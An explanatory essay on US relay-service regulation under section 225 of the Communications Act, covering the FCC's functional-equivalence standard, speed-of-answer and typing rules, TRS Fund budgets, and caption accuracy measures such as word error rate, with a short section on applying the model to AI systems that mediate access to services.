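# Functional Equivalence in US Relay-Service Regulation and as a Model for AI Performance Requirements

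## Relay services and the legal goal of functional equivalence

Telecommunications relay services (TRS) convert between speech and text or sign language so that people who are deaf, hard of hearing, deafblind or speech-disabled can hold phone calls with people who talk and listen. Title IV of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 added section 225 to the Communications Act, which requires these services throughout the United States and calls for them to be "functionally equivalent" to ordinary voice telephony. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and broadcasting companies, has been developing rules to implement that standard ever since.

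Relay services existed before the Act. *Implementing the Telecommunications Provisions*, an early account of the Act, reports that by 1990 about 40 states either ran a statewide relay system or had concrete plans for one. Many of those systems restricted the calls they took, or blocked too many callers to satisfy the Act. The FCC issued its first rules in 1991, and uniform national service began on July 26, 1993.

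### A captioned call, a typed call and a video call

Take someone who rings a pharmacy about a prescription. How the call runs depends on what the caller can hear, say and sign.

A caller who speaks but has difficulty hearing can use internet protocol captioned telephone service (IP CTS). When she calls a pharmacist, she talks in her own voice, and she hears the pharmacist's reply and reads captions of it on a screen. The provider captions only the pharmacist's speech, either with the help of a communications assistant (CA), the human operator who relays a call, or solely with automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text.

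In a typed call over the internet, IP Relay, both sides do. The caller types a question, a CA reads it aloud to the pharmacist, the pharmacist answers in speech, and the CA types the answer back. Software can also do both jobs. In late 2024 the FCC certified two providers to run IP Relay with ASR in one direction, a synthetic voice in the other, and no human assistant on the line, according to the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from January of that year. (The FCC publishes nearly all its relay decisions under that one title, so the date has to tell them apart.)

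Video relay service (VRS) is for people who use American Sign Language. The caller signs to a camera, and an interpreter, who is the CA in this kind of call, watches over a broadband link. The interpreter voices the message to the pharmacist and signs the pharmacist's reply to the caller.

The FCC's November 2025 notice lists three older forms of relay alongside the three above, and these need no internet connection. In TTY Relay, the user types on a text telephone (TTY), which sends the characters over an ordinary phone line. Captioned telephone service (CTS) provides captioned calls without the internet. In speech-to-speech relay (STS), a specially trained CA repeats the words of a person whose speech others find hard to follow. Video relay also has a variant for deafblind signers, in which the CA voices their signing and types the other person's reply, which can appear on a Braille display.

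The forms of relay differ in how well users can check them. A captions user may hear enough of the reply to notice when a caption does not match it. A deaf signer cannot hear whether the interpreter voiced the sentence she signed and has to infer this from the answer.

### What section 225 requires

Section 225 defines relay services as telephone transmission services that let a person with a hearing or speech disability communicate "in a manner that is functionally equivalent to the ability" of a person without one to communicate by voice. The original definition, which the FCC quoted in a March 2000 order, required a "hearing individual" at the other end of the call. Congress changed this in October 2010, according to an editorial note in CounselStack's copy of the statute. The definition now covers communication with "one or more individuals", which includes a call from a signer to a captions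 user.

This definition sets the standard by another person's ability. It gives no figure for speed or accuracy, and the standard rises whenever voice telephony improves. The FCC acknowledged this in 2000: "Functional equivalence is, by nature, a continuing goal that requires periodic reassessment." In the same order, the FCC treated reaching the relay centre as the equivalent of getting a dial tone, because a TTY user has to reach the centre before the CA can dial the other party. A regulator can then set a time limit for reaching the centre based on how long a voice caller waits for a dial tone. The National Association of the Deaf, an advocacy group, holds that relay has still not reached the goal, and has urged the FCC to go beyond preserving existing services.

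Along with the definition, Congress imposed duties on the FCC and telephone carriers. The FCC must ensure that relay is available "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner". Carriers must provide it throughout the areas they serve, on their own, through a contractor or through a state programme. In the text that CustomsMobile reprints, the FCC's regulations must establish minimum standards, require relay to run 24 hours a day, and require that users pay rates "no greater than the rates paid" for equivalent voice calls. In the copy in PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, the regulations must also prohibit relay operators from refusing calls or limiting their length, disclosing what the parties said, keeping records of it after the call ends, or intentionally altering the conversation. The regulations must also encourage the use of existing technology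 and "not discourage or impair the development of improved technology".

Some relay requirements reflect the telephone market of 1990, when the price of a call depended partly on distance. The FCC's *Measures to Modernize TRS Regulations* (2020) proposed repealing two such rules for every form of relay, one on equal access (a caller's choice of long-distance company) and one on billing options. Telephone service had changed, and few of the features these rules copied remained.

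### Where the commands pull against each other

These requirements can conflict, and text telephone (TTY) relay is the clearest current example. Interstate TTY relay use fell from about 30 million minutes in 2002 to 6.4 million in 2010, and the FCC's November 2025 notice gives a projection of just over 658,000 for 2025-26. A nationwide obligation to serve so few calls is hard to describe as "the most efficient manner" of providing relay, and the FCC proposed to let states drop the service. But some people still rely on TTYs, and several commenters worried about those who have no broadband or wireless access. For them, the requirement to provide relay "to the extent possible" is a reason to keep the service.

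The FCC replies that section 225 does not require any particular form of relay, that anyone with broadband can already use IP Relay, and that one national provider could carry TTY calls during the transition. This seems a sound reading of the statute, but the reply also depends on information the FCC did not have. In the same notice, the FCC asks the public how many TTY Relay users remain, where they live, and whether they can get reliable broadband.

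Automatic speech recognition (ASR) costs less than a human assistant, and the FCC wrote in January 2026 that ASR captions are often at least as accurate as human ones. A coalition of accessibility organisations doubted that fully automatic IP Relay performs as well as human-assisted relay in real calls, and asked for objective measures. The FCC then asked whether every IP Relay offering should include a human option. A rule protecting human assistants could conflict with the ban on discouraging improved technology, but without such a rule some users might have worse calls than before.

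The privacy requirements cause a smaller problem. A person with a speech disability may make several calls in a row, and an assistant who may not keep information from one call has to learn it again for the next. In 2000 the FCC let STS assistants retain information between calls if the user asks. It also let them facilitate a call, provided the user keeps control of the conversation and does not object. Both permissions are in some tension with a statute that bars operators from keeping records or altering conversations, but they make the call more like one a person without a speech disability would have.

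Under the price rule, users pay nothing extra for an interpreter, so they have little reason to use less of the interpreter's time. Someone else has to pay for that time.

### The FCC, the providers and the TRS Fund

All 50 states have FCC-approved relay programmes, mostly for the analog services, and contract with one of two companies, Hamilton Relay or T-Mobile Accessibility. Each state pays for analog calls within its borders. The Interstate TRS Fund pays for analog calls between states and for all internet relay calls, including those within a state. Telephone and internet-calling companies pay into the Fund, which pays relay providers by the minute.

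A company that wants this money for internet relay must first be certified by the FCC. In its application, it describes the service it plans to offer and explains how it will meet each of the mandatory minimum standards. These are the operational, technical and functional rules that a provider must meet to receive payment. Certification typically lasts five years. During that time, the provider files an annual compliance report and notifies the FCC of any substantive change to the service.

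Rolka Loube, the firm that administers the Fund, builds each year's budget from projected use. It multiplies the minutes it expects for each service by the payment per minute, adds overheads and a reserve, and subtracts whatever the previous year left over. For the year from July 2026 to June 2027 the FCC's order of June 30, 2026 approved these sums:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Gross requirement | $1,860.8 million |
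| of which two-month payment reserve | $280.6 million |
| of which administration | $28.0 million |
| of which equipment for deafblind people | $10.0 million |
| Surplus from the previous year | $297.3 million |
| Net requirement, which contributors must pay | $1,563.5 million |

For internet relay, contributors owe 2.276 per cent of the revenue they earn from end users. For analog relay, they owe 0.021 per cent of interstate and international revenue only. Rolka Loube's *TRS Contributors* shows which line of the FCC form carriers use to report revenue each percentage applies to. The FCC had put the net requirement at $1,479.6 million the year before, so the increase is about $84 million. The 2026 order gives the increase as $73 million, which fits a comparison with the requirement two years earlier.

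According to the FCC's 2025 notice, TTY Relay within states accounts for less than 2 million minutes a year and analog captioned calls for less than 2.5 million. The 2026 order sets payment rates for the large internet services without giving their minutes, but its budget allows a rough estimate. After the reserve, administration and equipment, about $1.54 billion remains, nearly all of it for providers. The main internet rates range from $0.95 a minute for software-only captions to $8.61 for a small video provider. At those rates, the budget covers between about 180 million and 1.6 billion minutes, which is many times the analog total even at the low end.

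An advisory council monitors the Fund. Its members include relay users, state regulators, companies that pay into the Fund and providers that receive money from it, according to Rolka Loube's *TRS Advisory Council*.

### Three kinds of regulatory standard

Section 225 specifies what relay must achieve but mostly leaves the FCC to choose the type of rule that will secure it. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, illustrates two types with cars. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, such as a limit on how much pollution a car may emit. A design standard prescribes the method or equipment, such as a particular type of catalytic converter in every car. Management-based regulation instead requires a firm to plan for, monitor and reduce its own risks. Food-safety rules, for example, make a cannery identify the points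 where contamination could enter, check them and keep records of the checks.

Montgomery and colleagues prefer performance standards because, they argue, firms know their own processes better than a regulator does and may find a cheaper way to achieve the same result. They concede that the result can be difficult to measure and that a firm may be unsure what will count as compliance, whereas a carmaker that has fitted the prescribed converter knows it has complied.

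The FCC's ASCII requirement for relay services is a good example of a design standard that went wrong. In 1991, most TTYs used the Baudot code, while personal computers exchanged data in ASCII. The FCC believed that ASCII was superior and would displace Baudot, so it required relay centres to handle both. ASCII never displaced Baudot, but providers were still maintaining hardware for it in 2022. Over three months of that year, ASCII calls totalled no more than 87 minutes, about 0.01 per cent of TTY relay use, according to the FCC's order of August 2026. T-Mobile asked for repeal in August 2022, and Hamilton Relay and the consumer groups that commented agreed. Repeal still took four years, though a temporary waiver applied from late 2024.

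A performance standard might instead have set how quickly and accurately a typed message had to get through, and providers could have dropped ASCII once their callers stopped using it. The FCC would then have needed a way to measure speed and accuracy, which is much harder than checking whether a machine accepts a code. The FCC uses both performance standards, such as the limit on how long callers wait for an answer, and design standards, such as the surviving requirement that TTY relay handle Baudot.

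### Mediating AI systems

A mediating AI system is one that people must use, or usually use, to reach a service such as benefits, health care or banking. An example is an automated agent that answers a benefits office's telephone. If the agent cannot interpret what a claimant says, she may never get as far as discussing her claim.

Nobody seems yet to have proposed in print that regulators apply the relay model to such systems, but its appeal to rule-writers is easy to see. A relay also stands between a person and nearly everything that person does by telephone, and its users often cannot tell when it has failed them. Congress responded by specifying the result it wanted, measured against what other people can already do, and the FCC has spent more than thirty years trying to enforce that standard as the technology changed. However, a relay carries a message to someone else, who then decides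 what to do about it, whereas a benefits agent may decide the matter itself. Regulators have also always been able to compare relay with ordinary voice calls, but an office that has closed its staffed phone line no longer has an existing service against which to judge equivalence.

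## How the goal became minimum service standards

Congress left the FCC to decide what an equivalent call would be like in practice. The FCC did so in 1991 by setting mandatory minimum standards, which it has revised many times since. They are in section 64.604 of Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FCC acknowledged in 2020 that the first standards reflected the voice telephone practices of their time.

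The table pairs the main rules with the features of voice telephony they imitate. It follows the FCC's *Mandatory minimum standards* (2021), except for emergency calls, which the FCC now regulates in another part of the code.

| Relay rule | Feature of voice telephony | Form of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of answer | A dial tone on picking up the phone | Share of calls answered within a set number of seconds |
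| Service at all hours | A line that works day and night | Required hours of operation |
| No refusing calls or limiting their length | A carrier that connects whatever the customer dials | Ban |
| Confidentiality | A conversation with no third person in it | Ban on disclosure and on keeping records |
| Verbatim relay, no intentional alteration | A line that carries the words as spoken | Duty and ban, with no measure of accuracy |
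| Typing at 60 words a minute | Words that arrive as the other person talks | Minimum speed in a test |
| Emergency calls | A 911 call that reaches the right local centre | Duty to transfer or route the call |

Only the rules on waiting time and typing speed set a measurable level of performance. The others require or prohibit specific actions by providers and communications assistants.

### Duties and bans

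Although section 225 requires relay to operate 24 hours a day, the FCC exempted any form of relay it did not require carriers to offer. It ended the exemption for video relay on January 1, 2006. Sorenson, a video relay company, had argued that night shifts would strain a limited pool of interpreters, but it was already operating around the clock when the FCC ruled in 2005. Hands On, a competitor that ran 20 hours a day, reported that its first and last hours together accounted for only 3 per cent of its minutes, so it expected a provider to need three or four more interpreters to cover the night. The FCC also reasoned that a limit on waiting times means less if providers can choose when to open. IP Relay and both kinds of captioned calling remain formally exempt. In November 2025 the FCC proposed to remove the exemption, which it believes no longer matches how providers operate.

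Like a telephone company's operator, the assistant may not refuse calls or limit their length. Relay must also handle every type of call that carriers normally offer, unless the provider proves that a type is infeasible. When an assistant reaches a recorded menu, they must alert the user. The provider must record the message, keep it until the call ends, and charge nothing for any further calls the user needs to get through the menu. To control billing, the FCC added an exception to the ban on cutting calls short. A video interpreter must disconnect when either party uses a privacy screen or stops responding for more than five minutes, unless the call is an emergency or someone is legitimately on hold.

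Relay calls need a confidentiality rule because they add a listener. Assistants may not disclose anything from a conversation, even where this conflicts with state or local law. The FCC noted in its March 2000 order that video relay makes privacy harder to protect. The interpreter can see and may recognise the caller, and anyone who can see the interpreter can follow the signing. The FCC therefore required video providers to take protective measures. It later required interpreters who work from home to use a separate, secure room.

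The statute bans communications assistants (CAs) from intentionally altering a conversation, and the FCC added a duty to relay it verbatim unless the user asks for a summary or for interpretation of American Sign Language (ASL). The verbatim duty prescribes a way to preserve the meaning that the ban protects. In speech-to-speech relay (STS), word-for-word repetition can make the message harder to convey. California, which already ran an STS service, told the FCC that assistants did better when they helped the call along. A caller may say one word several times before reaching the next, and a strictly verbatim assistant would repeat the word each time. Many callers also have poor short-term memory and benefit from a reminder to leave a phone number. In 2000 the FCC concluded that the verbatim duty, intended to make the assistant transparent, was "at odds with the best role of the CA". It dropped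 the duty for STS and kept the ban on alteration.

ASL raises a similar problem because its grammar differs from English, and some TTY users type English words in ASL order. If the assistant read these messages out exactly as typed, the other party might not understand, and the FCC accepted that such a call would not be functionally equivalent. The assistant therefore puts the message into standard spoken English on request.

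The FCC considered measuring how well assistants speak and decided against it. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association had suggested that, at least 80 per cent of the time, assistants should be able to relay a message without repeating it. The FCC replied that line noise could garble a message through no fault of the assistant, and that an accent that one listener cannot understand may be clear to another. These are reasonable objections to that particular test, but they left the rules with a precise limit on how long a caller waits for an assistant and no measure of whether the other party understood what the assistant said.

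The 2000 order required providers to transfer emergency calls automatically and immediately to the appropriate 911 operator, and to pass on the caller's number orally. These steps are less useful for a video call, which can come from any broadband connection. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), video providers must also give each user a ten-digit telephone number, so that a 911 call and the caller's location data reach the right agency.

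### How long a caller may wait

The 1991 rule required providers to answer 85 per cent of calls within 10 seconds and to dial the requested number within 30 seconds of receiving it. The rule did not specify the period over which to calculate the 85 per cent, and providers interpreted the requirement inconsistently. By 2000 the FCC had concluded that callers were still waiting too long.

The FCC therefore kept the numbers but rewrote the definitions. Under the revised rule, an answer counts only if the provider handles the call immediately, without placing it in a queue or on hold. The clock starts when the relay centre's equipment accepts the call from the telephone network. Providers must calculate their results daily and include abandoned calls, in which the caller hangs up before an assistant takes over. In the FCC's example, a centre that receives 1,000 calls in a day and answers 750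 within 10 seconds scores 75 per cent and fails. If 200 of the other callers hung up and the centre could exclude them, it would score 750 out of 800, or 94 per cent, and pass.

Several commenters wanted the FCC to raise the threshold to 90 or 95 per cent, and one wanted a limit of three seconds or less to be phased in. The FCC replied that the new definitions would lead to more calls being answered quickly than a higher threshold would. Its example supports this, since leaving out abandoned calls changed the score by 19 points.

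In December 2001 the FCC waived the speed-of-answer rule for video relay, which let providers collect payment from the TRS Fund without meeting that standard. The FCC wanted to attract companies to the new service and did not yet know how many people would use it. It intended the waiver to last two years but extended it twice. By April 2005 people were using about 1.8 million minutes of video relay a month, ten times as many as two years earlier, and some complained of long waits. In July 2005 the FCC decided it could no longer justify the waiver.

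The companies and consumer groups disagreed about what should replace it. The National Video Relay Service Coalition, a consumer group, asked for the text-relay standard of 85 per cent of calls answered within 10 seconds. AT&T and Hands On suggested 85 per cent within 30 seconds. Sorenson opposed any rule, but said that if there had to be one, it should require 80 per cent within four minutes in the first year and within three minutes in the second. The FCC settled on 80 per cent, with a time limit that fell in stages from 180 seconds to 120.

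The FCC gave the shortage of interpreters as its main reason for allowing video relay companies 120 seconds to answer a call, rather than 10. The Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf, a professional body, said there were far too few certified interpreters to staff video relay safely. Hiring interpreters for relay also left fewer for hospitals, schools and courts. Most of the individuals who responded to the FCC's 2005 request for comment opposed a rule on answer speed because they expected companies to meet it by hiring less qualified people. The 120-second limit was therefore a compromise that accounted for the shortage, and it allowed a much longer wait than voice callers have for a dial tone.

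The 2005 order also barred some easy ways for providers to improve their answer-speed results. Sorenson had proposed that when a user makes several calls in a row through one interpreter, each later call should count as answered in zero seconds. The FCC refused because the rule concerns the wait to reach an interpreter. It also banned call-backs, in which a caller hangs up and the provider rings when an interpreter is free. Sorenson and the Registry had wanted to offer call-backs as an option. The FCC argued that a person who picks up a telephone can place a call at once, and that call-backs would let the provider control when the call happened. The ban also has a drawback for users, since some would presumably rather do something else than watch a screen for two minutes.

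In June 2013, the FCC tried to bring video relay closer to the text standard by setting a stricter rule in its order *Structure and Practices of the Video Relay Service Program* (2013). According to the FCC's summary the next year, providers would have to answer 85 per cent of calls within 30 seconds from July 2014, with daily measurement from January 2014. The D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, vacated the requirement because the FCC had not addressed the extra labour costs.

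| Service and starting date | Share of calls | Time limit | Measuring period | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text relay, first rules (1991) | 85% | 10 seconds | Not specified | Revised in 2000 |
| Text relay, revised rules (2000) | 85% | 10 seconds | Daily | In force |
| Video relay, December 2001 | None | None | None | Waiver, until the end of 2005 |
| Video relay, January 2006 | 80% | 180 seconds | Monthly | Replaced |
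| Video relay, July 2006 | 80% | 150 seconds | Monthly | Replaced |
| Video relay, January 2007 | 80% | 120 seconds | Monthly | In force |
| Video relay, July 2014 | 85% | 30 seconds | Daily | Vacated in 2014 |

The FCC revisited the speed-of-answer rule for video relay in 2017, but the 2021 text of the code still requires providers to answer 80 per cent of calls within 120 seconds, measured monthly. The FCC's November 2025 notice does not propose changing the speed-of-answer percentages for text or video relay, and in section 64.604 its August 2026 order changed only the text-format rule. As of late 2026, a video relay provider may therefore still take more than two minutes to answer one call in five.

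### What the percentage leaves out

The rule for video relay counts late calls without regard to how late they are. Take two providers that each receive 1,000 calls in a month:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls answered in 5 seconds | 800 | 790 |
| Remaining calls | 200, after 20 minutes | 210, after 130 seconds |
| Share answered within 120 seconds | 80% | 79% |
| Result under the rule | Pass | Fail |
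| Mean wait | 244 seconds | about 31 seconds |

Provider A's mean wait is (800 × 5 + 200 × 1,200) ÷ 1,000, or 244 seconds. Provider B's is (790 × 5 + 210 × 130) ÷ 1,000, or 31.25 seconds. Provider B breaks the rule even though its callers wait about an eighth as long on average. Provider A still complies when abandoned calls are counted, because even if all 200 of its late callers hang up, it has answered 800 out of 1,000 calls in time.

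Once a caller has waited 121 seconds, answering that call no longer improves the provider's score, so a provider that cared only about its score would answer newer calls first. A separate rule prevents this by requiring providers to handle calls in the order they receive them, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Very long waits should therefore cluster when a provider is short of interpreters.

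The speed-of-answer rule has no second limit. If the FCC also required providers to answer 99 per cent of calls within five minutes, for example, Provider A would fail and Provider B would pass.

The measuring period also matters. Suppose a video provider receives 1,000 calls a day for 30 days. It answers 90 per cent of them within 120 seconds on 25 days, and 30 per cent on the other five. Over the month it has answered 24,000 of 30,000 calls in time, exactly 80 per cent, so it passes. With daily measurement, it would have failed on five days.

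Sprint and AT&T responded to the FCC's 1998 proposals by asking the agency to measure text relay over a longer period, because traffic varies from day to day. The FCC refused in its 2000 order, saying that managing staff was the providers' job and that consumers should not have to put up with delays when traffic was high. Five years later it allowed video providers the monthly period it had denied to text relay, because video providers were still learning how many interpreters they needed, though it recognised that good results late at night could offset poor ones at busy times.

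Daily measurement does not remove that problem. A provider might receive 600 calls during working hours and answer 420 of them within two minutes, then receive 400 in the evening and at night and answer them all in time. It would score 82 per cent for the day, although three in ten of its daytime callers waited more than two minutes. Hourly measurement would expose this, but a small provider might get only ten calls between three and four in the morning, and three late answers would put it in breach. A longer measurement period protects providers from breaches caused by bad luck, but it also excuses more bad planning.

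### Does compliance prove equivalence?

A 2010 court case raised the question of whether a provider that meets all these standards has delivered functional equivalence. The FCC had cut the rates it paid for video relay, and Sorenson, then the largest video provider, challenged the cut. Sorenson argued that lower rates could raise its average wait from 10 seconds to 20, and that its service would then fall short of what the statute requires.

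The FCC's *Uncited Preliminary Answer Brief* argued that the minimum standards define functional equivalence. It cited a 1990 House committee report, which expected the FCC to define functional equivalence through such standards, and the FCC's own 2004 ruling that a service that meets them is functionally equivalent. Sorenson objected that the FCC had described the 120-second limit as only a step towards functional equivalence. The FCC answered that 120 seconds was the only standard it had set and "therefore by definition constitutes functional equivalence".

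The Tenth Circuit federal appeals court agreed with the FCC. In *Sorenson Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Seymour (2011) reasoned that section 225 does not define "functionally equivalent" and so leaves the agency to define it. Even a 20-second average was far below the limit, and Sorenson had not claimed that it would breach the rule. The court relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 but left earlier decisions based on it standing. In a new dispute over the phrase, a court would have to find the best reading itself.

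Consumer groups have long held that functional equivalence requires more than meeting the minimum standards. In response to the FCC's 1998 proposals, one commenter said that answering 85 per cent of calls in 10 seconds was nowhere near functionally equivalent. The National Association of the Deaf still holds that relay falls short of the goal. The FCC's own orders lend support to this view. The agency wrote in 2000 that functional equivalence needs periodic reassessment, and in 2005 it called the new limits for video relay "a starting point".

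The FCC's position has a sound practical basis. The Fund pays for relay, and Sorenson was asking for more money. Without a fixed list, a company could claim that almost any improvement was necessary for equivalence and ask to be reimbursed. The FCC said in 2004 that it did not want the Fund to become "an unbounded source of funding" for features that companies chose to add.

The definition is much weaker as an account of what users receive. If the standards define equivalence, the FCC can achieve it by relaxing them. No speed-of-answer rule applied to video relay between December 2001 and the end of 2005, so on this reasoning a wait of any length was equivalent in speed to a dial tone. Yet in 2004 the FCC itself wrote that long waits undermined functional equivalence. The definition also makes a 10-second limit for text relay and a 120-second limit for video relay equally equivalent to a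 dial tone. Compliance determines what the Fund has to pay for, which was enough to decide Sorenson's case, but it is poor evidence that a deaf caller can use the telephone as readily as a hearing one.

Sorenson's figures support the same conclusion. Its average wait was 10 seconds, so the 120-second limit was not the reason it answered quickly. Competition is a more likely reason, since video relay is free to users and they can switch to a provider that answers sooner. The limit mainly protected callers from a much worse service than most were getting.

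### Standards tied to old equipment

The FCC set the typing standard in 2000. It had first planned not to set one, fearing that a minimum speed would shrink the pool of potential assistants. But consumers overwhelmingly wanted a standard, and nobody produced evidence of a shortage. California's relay programme reported that slow typing made callers hang up and try again, which lengthened calls and raised costs. Commenters suggested speeds from 60 to 100 words a minute.

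The FCC set the minimum typing speed at 60 words a minute because most TTY calls used the Baudot code, which carries about that many at its top speed of 45.5 baud. A faster typist would have had to wait for the line. In other respects the rule resembles a performance standard. Providers can reach the speed with speech recognition or auto-correct software, and they must test assistants by dictation, which is closer to the real task than copying a text.

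The 2021 text keeps the minimum typing speed of 60 words a minute and does not confine it to TTY calls. The November 2025 notice does not propose to change it. The minimum suited the slowest part of the system in 2000, the Baudot connection to a TTY, but most text relay no longer uses that connection. A person using IP Relay, for example, reads the assistant's typing on a computer or phone. If the other party speaks at 150 words a minute, an ordinary conversational pace, an assistant typing at 60 needs two and a half minutes to convey one minute of speech.

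The FCC took four years to repeal the requirement that TTY relay support the ASCII text format, although nobody defended it. T-Mobile counted 13 people using ASCII over three months in 2022, for about an hour in total. The company petitioned for repeal and, ten months later, in June 2023, asked for a temporary waiver. The FCC's staff did not grant one until November 2024, so the two remaining TTY relay companies had to keep supporting the format during those 17 months. The FCC proposed repeal in June 2025 and adopted it in August 2026.

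The FCC reported that Hamilton Relay received no requests for ASCII after the waiver took effect. Anyone still using ASCII can normally switch to Baudot by changing a setting on the same machine. Disability Belongs, an advocacy group, asked for free help with the transition. The FCC noted that the companies had promised technical support, and it decided not to require them to supply new devices. The amended rule still prescribes equipment, since it requires TTY relay to be able to communicate in Baudot.

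Waivers also kept other outdated rules in place. In 2014 the FCC exempted internet relay from the rules on choosing a long-distance company and on billing options, on condition that providers did not charge for long-distance calls. Analog relay providers asked for the same treatment in 2015 and received a two-year waiver in 2016, followed by two one-year extensions. The last extension ran until August 2020, when the FCC was due to vote on repeal. A waiver spares companies the expense of complying with an obsolete rule, but it also reduces the pressure on the regulator to decide whether the rule should exist.

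The November 2025 notice is a broader attempt to remove such rules. It would let states drop TTY relay, and the FCC encourages those that do to offer relay based on real-time text (RTT) instead. RTT sends each character over the internet as the user types it, and both parties can type at once. It is widespread on smartphones, but wired telephone networks do not yet support it natively, and many of the remaining TTY users depend on wired lines. The FCC therefore asks whether the Fund should support a nationwide RTT relay service, and whether a temporary national TTY service should continue until, for example, a full year passes without a call. The FCC would keep STS mandatory for now because it has no certified internet version.

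Several of the smaller deletions concern features that have mostly vanished from the telephone market. They include a duty to handle pay-per-call numbers and permission to refuse a call when the caller's credit authorisation fails. The FCC would also drop the duty to make "best efforts" to provide an assistant of the gender a caller requests. It imposed that duty because voice callers can usually tell the gender of the person they are talking to, but it now considers "best efforts" too difficult to enforce.

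The FCC's proposed change to the training rule would move it from a design standard towards a performance standard. At present, providers must ensure that assistants are "sufficiently trained to effectively meet" users' communication needs. The FCC would delete the reference to training, so providers would only have to ensure that assistants meet those needs effectively. Providers could then rely on an assistant's outside qualifications or experience. But the FCC proposes no test of effectiveness, so the rule would replace a training programme, which inspectors can check, with a result that nobody measures.

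The FCC's proposal about busy signals has the same weakness. When all the lines into a relay centre are full, a new call never arrives, so the speed-of-answer calculation leaves it out. In 2000 the FCC warned that ignoring these blocked calls gives an incomplete picture of service quality. It required centres to have enough capacity that no more than one call in a hundred would fail to get through at the busiest hour. It also required local telephone companies to supply figures on blocked calls when asked, because the relay centres had no other way to get them. The FCC now proposes to keep the capacity requirement but delete the telephone companies' duty to supply the figures, because it considers the capacity requirement and the speed-of-answer rule enough. Yet neither measures how many callers get a busy signal, since the first governs network design and the second covers only calls that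 arrive.

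## Measuring whether the message gets through

A relay provider can time a caller's wait without knowing anything about the conversation. On a captioned call, its equipment logs when the user asks for captions and when they start. The provider reports the wait for every call each month, and the limit is the same as for text relay. Accuracy is harder to measure because somebody has to compare the captions with a record of what the other person said, and the ban on keeping records of calls prevents providers from checking a sample of past calls. In the Federal Register's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018), the FCC asked whether anonymous callers could record test calls instead, or whether an outside tester could use scripts.

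Users can supply only part of the missing information. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) points out that a caption reader does not know what the speaker meant to say, and that two hearing transcribers may write down the same recording differently. The FCC also had no obvious benchmark for comprehension. The dial tone gave it a rough idea of how quickly a call should be answered, but voice telephony has no ready figure for how much of a call a hearing person understands.

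The confidentiality rule explains why providers did not audit real calls. It does not fully explain why the FCC went so long without an accuracy standard, because test calls involve no customer's private conversation and were possible from the start. In 2018 the Fund's administrator expected captioned calls over the internet (IP CTS) to make up about 78 per cent of the relay minutes the Fund paid for that year. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the FCC under contract, reported in *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) that there was still no standard for the accuracy, delay or overall communication of these calls.

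### From inquiry to a draft rule with blanks

In 2017 the FCC asked how to measure the quality of video relay, and in 2018 it asked the same about IP CTS. Before the second inquiry it consulted its Disability Advisory Committee, which replied in *Methods for Assessing the Quality of IP Captioned Telephone Service (IPCTS)* (2017). MITRE had already run usability tests for the FCC, and the committee wanted to see future test plans before testing began. It recommended test calls in which two people take turns speaking, with a range of accents, ages and topics. It also wanted researchers to find out whether some words should count more than others, and whether several errors close together confuse people more than scattered ones.

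The 2018 inquiry listed seven possible measures: accuracy, how closely captions keep up with speech, transcription speed, speed of answer, dropped calls, outages and usage. Accuracy had several competing definitions. The committee wanted to distinguish major errors, which change the meaning, from minor ones. MITRE preferred to distinguish completeness (the share of spoken words that appear on the screen in any form) from accuracy (the share that appear correctly). The FCC also mentioned a semantic error rate, the fraction of utterances whose meaning the captions get wrong.

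None of the seven measures comes close to covering the broader test that consumer groups had proposed in 2011. Under that test, a relay user should take an equal part in the whole conversation and experience the same emotional context as other callers.

The FCC decided in June 2018 that providers could caption calls with speech recognition alone, before it had settled on any of these measures. The Clear2Connect Coalition (2019), an advocacy group, objected that applications from software-only providers were pending while the FCC was still developing the metrics it needed to test them.

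In September 2020 the FCC drafted a rule, which appears in its *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021), that would have capped average caption delay and average word error rate (WER). Caption delay is the number of seconds between when a user can hear a word and when it appears on the screen. WER is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. The draft left both maximums blank.

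The FCC suggested two ways to set the accuracy figure. It could find out how many errors people can tolerate in a natural telephone conversation, or start from what providers already achieved and revise the figure later. The second way is quicker, but it would define an acceptable call by current performance. The FCC also noted that fully automatic services could deliver captions with an average delay of one or two seconds.

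The definition of delay created awkward incentives. If delay is measured until a word first appears, a provider can improve its score by showing a hasty guess and correcting it later. Measuring until the correction instead gives the provider a reason to leave the mistake alone. The draft also tied the two measures together by scoring captions as they stood within the permitted delay, so a word that came too late would presumably count as missing. But the limit applied to average delay, and the draft did not explain how to apply an average to a single word.

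Providers measured their own speed of answer, but the FCC tentatively concluded that they could not do the same for accuracy and delay, because the agency would have to supervise each company's methods. It asked whether it should run the tests itself or let the providers jointly appoint a tester. It also asked whether to retest a failing service every week and withhold payment until the service passed.

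More than five years later, in its January 2026 notice, the FCC said it was still developing quantitative standards for IP CTS. The August 2026 order amending the minimum standards dealt only with text formats. As of late 2026, no numerical limit on caption accuracy or delay appears to be in force, although the FCC's National Testing Lab measures both and the agency has used the results when approving software-only providers.

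### Five per cent and twenty per cent

The formula for word error rate is:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of substitutions, where the captions show a different word from the one spoken. D is the number of deletions, I the number of insertions, and N the number of words the person said. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100 per cent. For example, a one-word greeting captioned as two wrong words scores 200 per cent.

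Suppose a pharmacist tells a captions user: "Well, you should really not take these tablets with your blood pressure medicine, just until you actually see the doctor." That is 20 words. Here are two faulty captions of it:

| Caption | Deleted words | WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Well, you should really take these tablets with your blood pressure medicine, just until you actually see the doctor." | not | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |
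| "You should not take these tablets with your blood pressure medicine until you see the doctor." | well, really, just, actually | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |

The first caption could put the user in hospital, and nothing in it looks wrong. The second is arguably clearer than what the pharmacist said, but its error rate is four times as high.

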